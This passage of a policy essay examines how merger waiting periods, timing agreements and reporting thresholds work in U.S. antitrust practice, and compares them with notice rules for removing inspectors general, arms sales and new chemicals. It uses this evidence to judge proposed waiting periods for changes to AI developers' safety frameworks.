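That may be changing. In July 2026, twelve state attorneys general sued to block the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery after the Justice Department decided not to. The court has scheduled the trial for March 2, 2027. A group of states also objected to the department's settlement with HPE and asked to join the case, arguing that the remedy didn't fix the harm the department had alleged.

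Customers and competitors can sue too, but they rarely do. They can't demand documents before filing a complaint, and they can't collect damages from a merger that hasn't happened yet. Judges are often skeptical of them if a federal agency has already investigated the deal. It's usually cheaper to complain to the agency and hope it sues.

States and private parties, like the federal agencies, can sue after a merger has closed. Private victories are rare, but in 2018 a federal court found divestiture appropriate in a suit by Steves & Sons against Jeld-Wen. A jury had also awarded Steves about $12 million for past losses and $46 million for lost future profits under the Clayton Act, before the tripling that antitrust law provides.

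Having several possible plaintiffs is useful because one agency may not want to act. The President can already direct the Justice Department's priorities, and MLex expects people to remember the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* for transforming the FTC's independence. If both agencies answer to the same White House, the FTC is less of a safeguard when the Justice Department declines to sue. The Paramount case would not exist if only federal officials could sue.

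### What a timing agreement contains

The final 30 days after a second request are rarely enough for an agency to finish its work. The staff have to study the last documents, question executives, hear the companies' arguments and write a recommendation. At the FTC, the commissioners then have to vote. So the agencies almost always ask for a timing agreement, a contract in which the merging companies promise the agency more time than the statute gives.

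The FTC published a standard version, the Model Timing Agreement, in August 2018. DealLawyers.com's *Antitrust* (2018) covered it on August 23. The FTC revised the text in February 2019 but kept the same basic schedule.

The companies promise not to close for 60 to 90 days after both have substantially complied with the second request. The FTC may ask for more than 90 days in a complicated case. The companies also give 30 days' notice before they certify compliance and another 30 days' notice before they close. They must genuinely expect to be able to close on the date they name, because otherwise FTC staff might rush to court over a deal that wasn't ready.

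The companies agree in advance to accept a temporary restraining order, a short-term court order, if the FTC sues by the planned closing date. The order prevents them from closing until after the fifth business day following the ruling on a preliminary injunction, or until a later date the judge sets. If the FTC loses, it has those few days to ask an appeals court for emergency help.

The companies also promise not to sue to have a judge declare the deal legal. The agreement doesn't bind the commissioners, who can still challenge the deal after the agreed time runs out.

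A timing agreement doesn't change the statutory waiting period. As Collins explains, a company that closed after that period but before the agreed date would be breaking its contract, not the HSR Act, so it wouldn't face the Act's daily penalties for gun jumping.

The Justice Department revised its own model timing agreement in July 2026. The companies must wait 60 days after compliance, down from 90 in the 2022 version, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* (2026). They must also give 14 days' notice before closing. If the department sues without a settlement, the companies must wait until the tenth day after the court enters judgment, and can then close only if the judgment allows it, so the department doesn't have to ask for a preliminary injunction.

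### Why companies agree to wait

Suppose two merging companies refuse to sign a timing agreement. They comply with the second request and announce that they'll close in 30 days. The agency's staff haven't finished reading the documents, and if they do nothing, they may have to try to break up the merged company later. Their safest course is to prepare a lawsuit immediately. The companies avoid the extra month or two of waiting under an agreement, but they may spend more than six months in court instead.

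The FTC warned in its announcement that companies that limit the staff's time may also lose their chance to meet the bureau's leaders or the commissioners, who would be busy deciding whether to sue. Those meetings are the companies' last chance to change the agency's mind or negotiate a settlement. Collins says that companies usually agree to give more time unless they think further discussion is futile.

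In return, the companies get a clearer schedule and some cooperation. The FTC's staff promise to make a good-faith effort to explain their concerns and respond to the companies' economic analysis. They also promise to report gaps in the document production as soon as practicable. Agreeing to a restraining order in advance spares both sides a preliminary court fight that the companies would probably lose.

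FTC timing agreements became less favorable to companies in at least one respect. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2018) noted that earlier agreements guaranteed a "state of play" meeting at a set time after compliance, where the staff would tell the companies what they thought of the merger. The 2018 model agreement did not guarantee this meeting.

The Justice Department offers companies more, including limits on how many employees' files they have to search and how many executives it will question under oath. For companies on its new fast track, which produce the priority documents first, it offers a meeting with its leadership within 21 days and a decision on how to proceed within another 14. According to Davis Polk's *DOJ Revives Expedited Merger Review Process* (2026), the FTC has used a similar "quick look" in some deals but has announced no formal program.

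Collins thinks few companies should accept even this offer, because they can usually negotiate the same limits on documents and testimony without signing the model agreement. On the fast track, they might spend months producing priority documents and then have to produce everything else anyway.

His main objection is to the promise not to sue. If an agency claims that a company hasn't substantially complied, the company's best leverage is to ask a judge to decide. Blockbuster had the chance to force the issue in 2005, during its hostile bid for Hollywood Video, when the FTC went to court claiming that Blockbuster's response was incomplete. Blockbuster was in a hurry and was happy to fight. The FTC soon settled for a short extension that fitted Blockbuster's timetable. (Collins was Blockbuster's lead lawyer, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

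Although Collins, a lawyer, calls the model agreement a bad deal, he still expects his clients to give the government time it has no legal right to. He says companies can simply promise not to close for a further period, often 30 days, and that the Justice Department will accept this without the other terms.

This is fairly strong evidence that the power to sue creates time for review, much as some buyers refile and wait another month to try to avoid a second request. An AI developer might volunteer a delay to protect its reputation, but we can't learn from merger practice how often that would happen, because every merging company faces an agency that can sue it.

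### One deal from filing to closing

The following example uses the FTC's model and assumes that the companies need 120 days to answer the second request. It ignores adjustments for weekends and holidays.

| Day | What happens | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both companies file | They choose the date |
| 30 | The FTC issues a second request | Last day the HSR Act allows |
| 110 | Last day to sign the timing agreement without delaying the later steps | The agreement needs 10 days before the first notice |
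| 120 | The companies announce that they will certify compliance | 30 days' notice |
| 150 | Both companies certify substantial compliance | They have finished producing documents |
| 180 | The statutory wait ends | 30 days after compliance |
| 180 to 210 | The companies announce when they will close | 30 days' notice |
| 210 to 240 | Earliest closing date | 60 to 90 days after compliance |

The statute's two fixed waits account for only 60 of these days. Producing the documents takes 120, and the timing agreement adds 30 to 60. A law that copied only the well-known 30-day waiting period would leave out most of the time the agencies spend working.

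If the FTC sued on day 210, Collins estimates that the companies would wait about six and a half months for a ruling on a preliminary injunction, until roughly day 408. Even if they won, they couldn't close until about a week later, more than thirteen months after filing. The wait might be longer under the FTC's new approach. The Henkel judgment came eight months after the complaint.

### How long reviews have actually taken

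Real investigations in 2025 lasted much longer than this example. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports that second-request investigations whose outcome an agency announced averaged 12.3 months, the longest average in about 30 years. Those that ended without an announcement averaged 11.1 months.

The averages then fell. In the first half of 2026 they were 9.9 months with an announcement, 8.2 without, and 9.1 overall, according to the mid-2026 edition of *Transparency In Merger Enforcement*. The Justice Department averaged 8.0 months and the FTC 10.4.

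Akin Gump appears to start counting when the companies announce or sign a deal, while the example starts at filing. Companies typically took three to six weeks to file under the longer form that most of these deals used. Adding that time brings the example to between seven and a half and a little over nine months, close to the average for early 2026.

Changing one assumption reproduces the 2025 average. If the companies took 38 weeks to answer the second request, the top of the range Collins gives, the earliest closing date would move to between day 356 and day 386, about a year after filing. Akin Gump attributes the long averages to the many cases that began under the Biden administration. Both explanations could be true, since the firm's averages don't separate the time companies spent producing documents from the time the agency spent reading them.

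The evidence for the 2026 improvement is also weaker than the averages suggest. Akin Gump's breakdown of outcomes for the half-year covers only 16 investigations, so a few slow cases could change the averages. None of the 16 ended in a complaint, and the federal agencies let 14 of the deals go ahead, seven of them after a settlement. The agencies may have become more efficient, easier to satisfy, or both.

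At the start of 2026, the firm advised allowing 10 to 12 months for an investigation and another five to seven if the case went to court. Companies planning a merger therefore have to prepare for a wait of up to 19 months, although the statute's fixed periods add up to two months.

### The five conditions

Each of the five conditions for effective review does a different job in this system:

1. The agencies get notice before the change, while the companies are still separate and a judge can keep them that way.
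2. They have the power to demand information, and the final wait doesn't start until the companies have substantially complied.
3. They have a standard to judge by, because Section 7 gives the agency, the companies and the judge the same question to answer.
4. They can get a remedy in time, since a court can forbid the closing and the companies usually agree to wait for its ruling.
5. They have the staff and the will to sue, without which companies would have little reason to sign a timing agreement or offer to sell part of a business.

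## What happened when some mergers no longer had to be notified

In February 2001, the companies in more than 1,700 mergers a year stopped having to notify the government. Congress had raised the reporting threshold from $15 million to $50 million, so companies in deals between those values no longer had to file, pay a fee or wait. The law on which mergers are illegal stayed the same, and the agencies could still sue over any of these deals.

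If competitors started merging more often once these smaller deals no longer had to be notified, then review had probably been holding many of them back.

### The 2001 threshold

The economist Thomas Wollmann tested this in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), using records of about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. He compared deals that the new threshold exempted with larger deals that companies had to report throughout. He also treated companies with the same industry code as competitors and separated mergers between them from the rest.

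His *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) gives yearly averages before and after the change, leaving out 2001 itself.

| Yearly average | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exempt deals: notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Newly exempt deals: investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Newly exempt deals: mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Larger deals: notifications | 1,240 | 950 |
| Larger deals: investigations | 286 | 250 |
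| Larger deals: mergers | 1,536 | 1,271 |

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell by more than 90%, compared with 13% for the larger deals. The 12 that remained are a rough estimate, because Wollmann had only the Justice Department's count for unreported deals and doubled it to account for the FTC's. By the same method, the agencies had investigated about 25 unreported deals a year before 2001, so they don't seem to have made up for the missing notices by searching harder.

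The table shows that mergers became less common in both groups after the busy late 1990s, and that the newly exempt group shrank more. Wollmann found that the exemption affected the kind of merger. Mergers between competitors made up a growing share of the newly exempt deals, but not of the larger ones.

The simplest version of his calculation leaves out deals above $150 million. After 2001, the yearly number of newly exempt mergers between competitors rose by about 293 relative to other newly exempt mergers. Among deals worth $50 million to $150 million, which companies still had to report, the relative rise was about 58. He estimates the exemption's effect as the difference, 235 mergers a year, or about a fifth more mergers between competitors than he would otherwise expect.

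The estimate is 324 mergers a year with the very large deals included. Leaving out software companies instead reduces it to 241. Wollmann describes the results of these checks as very close to his main ones. Measured in numbers of mergers, they are about a quarter lower but still several times their standard errors.

The estimate is much weaker in dollars because a few giant mergers dominate the totals. It comes to an extra $9 billion of mergers a year with a standard error of $42 billion, which is too noisy to be useful. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) says the change concentrated over $50 billion of U.S. output in ten years. One way to get roughly that figure is to multiply the 324 mergers by ten years and by the acquired companies' average revenue, about $15 million. The figure measures the size of the businesses that competitors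 bought and doesn't show how much harm the mergers did.

*The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026), a newer study, also associates the reform with more mergers within industries and with companies buying one rival after another. The pattern was stronger in services.

### Were the extra mergers harmful?

Soon after Wollmann's article appeared, Alec Stapp criticized the conclusions people were drawing from it. In *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019), he accepted that raising the threshold had changed merger activity but objected to calling the result harmful.

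Stapp objected partly to the industry codes, because two funeral homes share a code even if they are a thousand miles apart and have never competed for a customer. He cited work by Werden and Froeb on 80 price-fixing indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the official industry was at least 100 times the size of the market the cartel had affected.

Many of the companies Wollmann counted as competitors therefore probably weren't. But this mistake alone seems unlikely to have produced his result, since he used the same codes before and after 2001 and for both sizes of deal. Companies that don't compete have little to fear from an antitrust review, so including them should make the effect look smaller.

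Stapp also pointed out that the data don't show which mergers were harmful and which were useful. Companies may have bought smaller rivals because doing so had become cheaper and more predictable, or because they feared that an agency would challenge a harmless deal. Wollmann had conceded much of this, writing that his findings alone didn't show that one threshold was better than another, because raising it might save companies money and free the agencies' staff for other cases.

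Finally, Stapp noted that blocked mergers were very rare both before the change (13 a year) and after it (9 a year), so the study couldn't show much about them. This is true, but a count of blocked mergers would miss most of what Wollmann was looking for, because it leaves out mergers that rivals never proposed because they expected an agency to stop them.

Stapp was right that the 2019 article did not show harm. To show it, somebody had to look at what happened to customers.

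### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann studied kidney dialysis mergers in *How to Get Away with Merger*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* has accepted. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics near home. A town may have only two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million, and one can buy the other in a deal far below the reporting threshold. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics mainly compete on quality.

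About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report about half of these purchases. The FTC prevented around 300, usually by requiring the buyer to sell the clinics that raised concerns.

Wollmann calculated how much each purchase would concentrate the local market by multiplying the buyer's percentage market share by the target's and doubling the result. If two clinics each treat half the patients in a town, their merger scores 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000. If each treats a tenth, it scores 200.

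When companies had to report a purchase, the FTC almost never intervened if this score was low, but it forced a sale in nearly 90% of the purchases that would have created the most concentrated markets. It almost never intervened in purchases exempt from reporting, even those that created a local monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely, other things being equal.

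He also found that after exempt purchases with high scores (above about 500), patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Both figures adjust for how sick the patients were, and both rates had been stable before the purchases.

Wollmann also simulated what would have happened if companies had reported every dialysis merger in those years. He puts the benefits, mostly from longer lives, at $2.1 billion and the cost to the agencies at $10 million. The $10 million excludes what the companies would have spent on filing. But even at $100,000 for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt clinic purchases, filing would have cost about $200 million, a tenth of the benefit.

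Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance* summarizes research that attributes most of the decline in care to the strategy of the chain that bought the clinic. The research also found that dialysis patients rarely switch clinics and hardly respond to changes in quality. If so, losing a local rival can't fully explain the decline.

Wollmann found that care got worse after purchases that removed local competition, compared with those that didn't. Because a chain should bring its strategy to every clinic it buys, this comparison partly separates the effect of lost competition from that of the chain's strategy. His estimate of the harm still depends on why quality fell, but his finding about enforcement doesn't, and it matters more here. The FTC had the same lawyers and the same law whether or not a purchase had to be reported, but it rarely stopped the ones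 that didn't.

Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann then worked, called it "an open question" whether small mergers in other industries are as harmful.

### Hospitals

Evidence from hospitals points the other way. In *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023) studied 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016. Because Brand and Rosenbaum worked at the FTC, the team could check which mergers the hospitals had reported instead of guessing from the size of each merger. Prices rose by about 5% on average after a merger, and the researchers found no evidence that they rose more after unreported mergers.

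One possible reason is that health insurers were watching. An insurer negotiates with every large hospital in its area, so it would soon hear about a merger that threatened to raise its costs and could call the FTC even if no one had filed a form. A dialysis patient is much less likely to report a merger to the FTC.

Brand and colleagues caution that they studied only completed mergers and did not model how different enforcement would change the mix of mergers. If the duty to report deterred firms from proposing the worst deals, the remaining reported mergers could look much like the unreported ones.

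Changes to an AI developer's published safety framework are probably closer to the hospital case, because researchers, journalists and rival companies read these documents and can compare the old text with the new. Unpublished changes to internal guidance would be more like the clinic purchases that the FTC missed.

### Deals kept below the threshold

Companies can also avoid review by adjusting the deal, as the FTC alleged Edwards did. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart studied U.S. deals from 2001 to 2019 (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog) and found that an unusual number were worth slightly less than the reporting threshold. The cluster moved with the threshold each year. Hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, showed no such cluster.

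Manipulating a price to avoid filing is illegal, but a buyer can make a low price acceptable in other ways. These deals more often included earnouts, which are payments that depend on how the business performs later. Earnouts also give the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. The buyer was also more likely to pay in cash, keep the target's chief executive and extend the insurance covering its directors.

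Mergers between competitors were especially likely to fall in the cluster, particularly if the companies were in the same state and in a concentrated industry. In retail, Kepler and colleagues found that prices rose after such deals for products that the merging companies' rivals also sold.

Companies may also keep quiet about exempt deals. Antitrust lawyers warn clients that a public announcement can alert the agencies to a merger they would otherwise miss, as Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. In his sample of more than 123,000 mergers, about 60% had no published price. After 2001, the number of these mergers grew by nearly 50% relative to the number with a published price.

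He estimated some of the missing prices from the buyers' accounts. If a public company spent $40 million on acquisitions in a year and made only one, that deal must have cost about $40 million. Most of these estimates were between $10 million and $100 million, so many of the deals would have been reportable under the old threshold but not the new one. Undisclosed prices became much more common when the threshold rose, and although some of these companies may have thought the price too unimportant to announce, that doesn't explain the increase.

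The price of a company is harder to disguise when its shares trade on a stock exchange. For this reason, Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* looked only at public companies that bought other public companies. Its closest comparison covered 201 deals within $10 million of the threshold. The merged companies' return on assets rose by 2.4 percentage points more after deals just below the threshold than after deals just above it.

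Aggarwal and Baxamusa conclude that these mergers reduced competition and deserve more scrutiny. The companies below the threshold made larger cuts to research spending, patenting and investment. Their higher profits could mean that they were saving money by merging without a review, but a more efficient company should put pressure on its competitors, and these companies' competitors became more profitable.

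One of their results fits Wollmann's account less well. They found no cluster of public-company deals below the threshold, even among competitors, and say that companies didn't seem to be deterred from mergers above it. But this test included only 152 mergers between competitors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Any AI law that exempted "minor" revisions from a waiting period would probably have the same problem. A developer could split a large change into several small ones, or describe a weaker commitment as a clarification. It would be simpler to require notice of every change and let the reviewer decide quickly which ones matter.

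### Separating delay from scrutiny

The 2001 exemption removed the filing, the fee and the wait at once, and made an investigation very unlikely. We therefore can't tell from Wollmann's studies how much the wait alone contributed.

Fear of investigation may have deterred mergers more than delay did. Every newly exempt company escaped the fee and the routine 30-day wait, but the shift was toward mergers between competitors, who had the most to fear from an investigation. If the routine wait had been a serious obstacle, we would expect many more small mergers of every kind, but the total for newly exempt deals fell by a quarter. This is only a clue, because competitors also had the most reason to expect a second request, which would bring a much longer delay.

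The history of hospital mergers makes it a little easier to separate the effect of a waiting period from the effect of being able to win in court. By the end of the 1990s, the FTC and the Justice Department had lost eight hospital merger cases in a row. The HSR Act's waiting period was in force throughout, but the agencies had no realistic prospect of persuading a judge. According to Brand and colleagues, there was effectively no antitrust enforcement against hospital mergers by the turn of the century.

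The FTC then studied completed mergers, developed better economic evidence and started winning again. From 2008 to 2016 it stopped seven of the nine hospital mergers it challenged. Prices three years after a merger were about 9% higher for hospitals that merged in 2009 but only 1% higher for those that merged in 2013. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the kinds of hospitals that merged also changed. Still, the improvement came without a longer statutory waiting period.

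In 2021, the agencies came closer to changing the delay alone. Until then, they had often ended the wait early for plainly harmless deals, in as little as 10 days, according to National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Temporarily Suspend Early Termination Hart Scott Rodino Waiting Periods*. On February 4, they stopped doing so. The FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, blamed a record number of filings during a pandemic and a change of leadership, and said the suspension would be brief.

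Figures from the FTC and DOJ show how long it lasted.

| Fiscal year | Deals reported | Requests for early termination | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,133 | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 2,124 | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 1,345 | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 780 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 858 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 911 | 265 |

In 2020, the agencies ended the waiting period early for more than half of all reported deals. Over the next few years they did so for almost none, so many low-risk deals had to wait up to about 20 days longer. The agencies' power to sue didn't change, and second requests stayed between 1.6% and 3.0% of deals.

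FTC commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented from the suspension, saying it would delay harmless deals and could hurt employees and struggling companies. *Early Termination's Termination*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, calls the suspension "a needless and costly burden" but doesn't estimate how many deals companies abandoned because of it.

There appears to be no published study of how the longer wait affected the number of deals. Total filings can't show this, because the wider economy could explain both the jump in fiscal 2021 and the fall in 2023. Companies reported 210 deals in January 2021, 278 in February and 322 in March, so they didn't suddenly stop filing when the wait got longer. A good study could compare deals slightly above the reporting threshold with deals slightly below it, since the wait got longer only for the larger ones.

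In a result from before the suspension, Brand and colleagues found that among hospital mergers without a second request, prices rose more when the agencies had ended the wait early than when they let it run. The extra days might have protected patients, but the agencies chose which waits to end, and they more often ended them for large hospital systems. It is at least as likely that the agencies misjudged those mergers, and another 20 days wouldn't necessarily have changed their minds.

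### When delay alone would deter

A simple model helps to show how delay and the chance of being blocked work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose a company goes ahead with a deal if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *ct* > 0

where *p* is the chance that somebody blocks the deal, *G* is the gain if it closes, *L* is the loss if it doesn't, *c* is the cost of each day's delay and *t* is the number of days. Let *G* be $100 million, *L* $80 million and *c* $0.2 million. The table gives the expected value of the deal in millions of dollars.

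| Chance of being blocked | No wait | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 94 | 27 |
| 10% | 82 | 76 | 9 |
| 20% | 64 | 58 | −9 |
| 60% | −8 | −14 | −81 |

With a 30-day wait, the company goes ahead if nobody can block the deal and gives up if the chance of it being blocked is 60%. The wait itself makes little difference to either decision. At 60%, the deal isn't worth pursuing even without a wait.

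Now suppose the deal becomes exempt. The wait disappears, and the chance of being blocked falls from 60% to 6%, the same 90% drop that Wollmann estimated for dialysis. The deal's value rises by about 103, from −14 to about 89, and only 6 of that comes from removing the wait. Exemption can therefore lead a company to go ahead with a merger that is just as illegal as it was before.

A year's delay, by contrast, costs $73 million, so a 20% chance of being blocked is enough to make the company give up. Without a delay, the chance would have to be above 56%. This may be why companies fear second requests so much, even when they think they would probably win in court.

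Delay alone deters the company only when *ct* is greater than *G*, which in this example takes more than 500 days. A 30-day wait would deter it if the deal were worth less than $6 million, or if each day's delay cost more than about $3.3 million, perhaps because the financing was about to expire.

An AI developer that wants to weaken its safety framework might face a review in which nobody could block the change, so *p* would be zero. If the wait held up a major release while competitors were launching their own models, each day of delay could be very expensive, and a month might be enough to make the developer reconsider. If the wait applied only to the wording and the developer could keep training meanwhile, *c* would be close to zero, and the wait would deter only changes the developer hardly cared about.

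The model leaves out what public criticism would cost the developer. With a 30-day wait and the numbers above, the developer would give up the change only if that criticism cost it at least $94 million.

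## Other waiting periods, with and without someone able to stop the change

The merger agencies could sue throughout the period that Wollmann and others studied, so the merger record can't show what a waiting period does when nobody can stop the change. Some other American laws come closer to that situation. Congress is supposed to get 30 days' notice before a president removes an inspector general, but the notice gives it no power to block the removal. It gets similar notice of large arms sales and can stop one, though usually only by overriding a veto. Regulators of chemicals and electricity have stronger powers. Workers who get 60 days' notice of a mass layoff have no power over it.

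### Removing an inspector general

Inspectors general look for fraud and waste inside federal agencies. The president can remove them, and Donald Trump removed several in his first term with little explanation beyond a "loss of confidence". According to Law & Crime, Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the president to give 30 days' notice of a removal and "detailed and case-specific reasons" for it.

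On January 24, 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice or reasons. They got a two-sentence email about "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. CBS News reported that the firings were "effective immediately". The top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for the missing notice and reasons, and months later a judge noted that he had not responded.

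Eight of the inspectors general sued on February 12. If Trump had given proper notice on the day of the firings, the 30 days would have run out on February 23. The judge, Ana Reyes, didn't hold the main hearing until March 27. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she had already asked the plaintiffs in a March 6 order why the public interest favored reinstating them, since they might serve only 30 days and spend those on administrative leave.

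She ruled on September 24, eight months after the firings. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) quotes her as finding it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice the same day and remove them again a month later. To get an injunction, the plaintiffs had to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she concluded losing 30 days of work wasn't enough. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

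Reyes postponed her decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*. As of July 22, 2026, the docket listed no appeal against her ruling. That month she told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the rest of the case without a trial. The inspectors general may eventually get some money, but by September 2025 the Senate had confirmed a new inspector general at Veterans Affairs, where one of the plaintiffs had worked.

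This case is limited as evidence because Trump skipped the wait, so we don't know what Congress would have done with it. Senators from both parties might have talked him out of one or two of the removals if he had needed to give a separate reason for each. The case does show how hard it is to enforce a right to notice when the right guarantees only notice. By the time a court can act, the period is over, and the judge has to ask what another 30 days would achieve.

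A court was much more willing to step in when a removal required approval. Under reforms from 2021, the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, can be removed only if an advisory board agrees. In summer 2025 officials tried to move the director, Michael Abramowitz, to a management post in North Carolina. When he declined, they told him he was being removed, without asking the board. A district judge permanently blocked the removal, and in November 2026 three appeals judges unanimously upheld that order, according to *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState.

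The board could hardly have approved anything, because Trump had dismissed six of its seven members in January 2025 and their seats were still empty. Abramowitz kept his job because the law required the board's approval. If it had required only notice, the vacancies would not have been an obstacle. The president can still get his way, but he must first nominate new members and have the Senate confirm them.

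At the oral argument, Judge Florence Pan pressed the government on what would happen if Abramowitz had to take his complaint to an administrative board instead of a court. He would be out of office for perhaps five years without the approval Congress required. "It's really about the timing, right?" she asked, according to Law & Crime's *Judges seem skeptical of Kari Lake's pitch for ousting VOA head*.

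The same administration ignored the law in both cases, and only the official whose removal needed approval kept his job. The cases aren't a controlled comparison, though, because the posts and the constitutional arguments about them differ.

### Arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act gives Congress 30 days' notice before the government concludes a large weapons sale to another country, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other allies. For most countries, the rule covers major equipment worth at least $14 million and other defense articles or services worth at least $50 million. Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president, who proposed the sale, will almost certainly veto it. Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto.

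Congress has never blocked an arms sale in this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). The service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists 102 attempts by joint resolution up to March 2022. One of these resolutions, about weapons for Jordan, passed the Senate 97–1 and became law in 1985, leading President Reagan to postpone the sale.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when Reagan wanted to sell missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted 73–22 and the House 356–62 for a resolution against the sale. Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate voted 66–34 to override him, one vote short of the required two-thirds. Reagan had dropped 200 Stinger launchers and 600 reloads from the proposal on the day of his veto, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

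Until early that year, the law had let Congress stop a sale by a simple majority in each chamber, with no chance for a veto. Congress changed it because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983, in an unrelated case, that measures with legal force must go to the president. Under the old procedure, the 1986 votes would have been more than enough to block the missiles. The notice period was 30 days both before and after the change, so the difference came entirely from who had the power to stop a sale.

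I'd be tempted to call this a natural experiment, but it isn't a clean one.

Members may vote against a sale more freely when they expect a veto to let it go ahead. Congress never stopped a sale under the old procedure either. Members introduced 172 resolutions of the older kind, and only one, on the 1981 sale of radar planes to Saudi Arabia, reached a vote in both chambers. The House voted 301–111 to block the sale, but the Senate rejected the resolution 48–52 after Reagan made written commitments about the sale. Congress later required him to certify, before delivery, that those commitments had been met.

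Counting blocked sales misses some of what Congress achieves, just as counting court victories misses some of what the merger agencies achieve. Much of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department tells the relevant committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before that notice, and it generally holds off if a member raises serious concerns. It doesn't have to, but Congress controls money and other legislation that the administration wants. In 2016 the Senate voted 71–24 to shelve a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan. Members of Congress still objected to subsidizing the planes, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired when Pakistan didn't accept it in time.

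This is probably the best evidence here that a wait can change a decision even if a formal veto is nearly out of reach. A veto was still possible, though, as Reagan was negotiating with a Senate that came within one vote of beating him.

The 30-day wait achieves less when opposition is weaker. In April 2026 the Senate rejected two resolutions against selling bulldozers and bombs to Israel, by 40–59 and 36–63. Senator Bernie Sanders had forced the votes partly to pressure his colleagues, and Associated Press' *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026) reports that the number of Democrats voting with him had more than doubled in less than two years. The votes didn't stop the sales, but they gave the public a record of each senator's position.

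A president can also skip the wait by declaring an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration did so for 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Congress passed three resolutions against them, but Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate's attempts to override the vetoes failed with about 53% of the vote. The Biden administration used the same power for sales to Ukraine and Israel.

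Use of the exception has since grown much larger. In March 2026 the administration used it for more than $23 billion of sales to Gulf states and Jordan, including some it had never formally submitted to Congress, according to Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*. Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026) reports that the administration waived review of another $8.6 billion on May 1, more than three weeks into a ceasefire with Iran. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* describes these waivers as increasingly common.

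Some of these cases may well have been real emergencies, but the official who wants to avoid the wait also decides whether there is an emergency. An AI developer would have the same conflict of interest if it could waive its own waiting period because a competitor was about to release a dangerous model.

### New chemicals, before and after 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing in that time. The agency could restrict a chemical, but it had to find a reason and act before the deadline, often with little safety data.

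By 2005 the EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 (11%) of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, according to *Chemical Regulation*, a report from that year by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The other 89% weren't necessarily dangerous, but for most of them nobody had to sign a finding that they were safe.

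Congress reversed the default in June 2016, so the EPA now has to make a finding on every new chemical before production can start. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can proceed. If the agency has too little information to judge, or thinks the chemical may present such a risk, it has to issue an order restricting it. If the EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

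Orders restricting new chemicals became much more common after the change, as expected from a law that requires them whenever information is lacking. Reviews also became much slower. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the GAO found that the EPA had usually met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time since 2017, and partly blamed poor workforce planning.

More restrictions don't prove that people are safer. Some of the delayed chemicals may have been less harmful than the ones they would have replaced, in which case the delay itself did harm. But the change shows who bears the consequences when a reviewer is short of staff. If a company can go ahead unless the reviewer objects, the public bears the risk of whatever the reviewer didn't have time to read. When the law requires a finding first, the company has to wait, which gives it a good reason to lobby for more funding for the reviewer.

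Merger review falls between these two arrangements, because the agency can extend the waiting period by making a second request. A rule for AI safety policies that copied the 30-day wait but not the second request would most resemble the chemicals law before 2016, except that under that law the EPA could at least issue an order.

### Electricity rates

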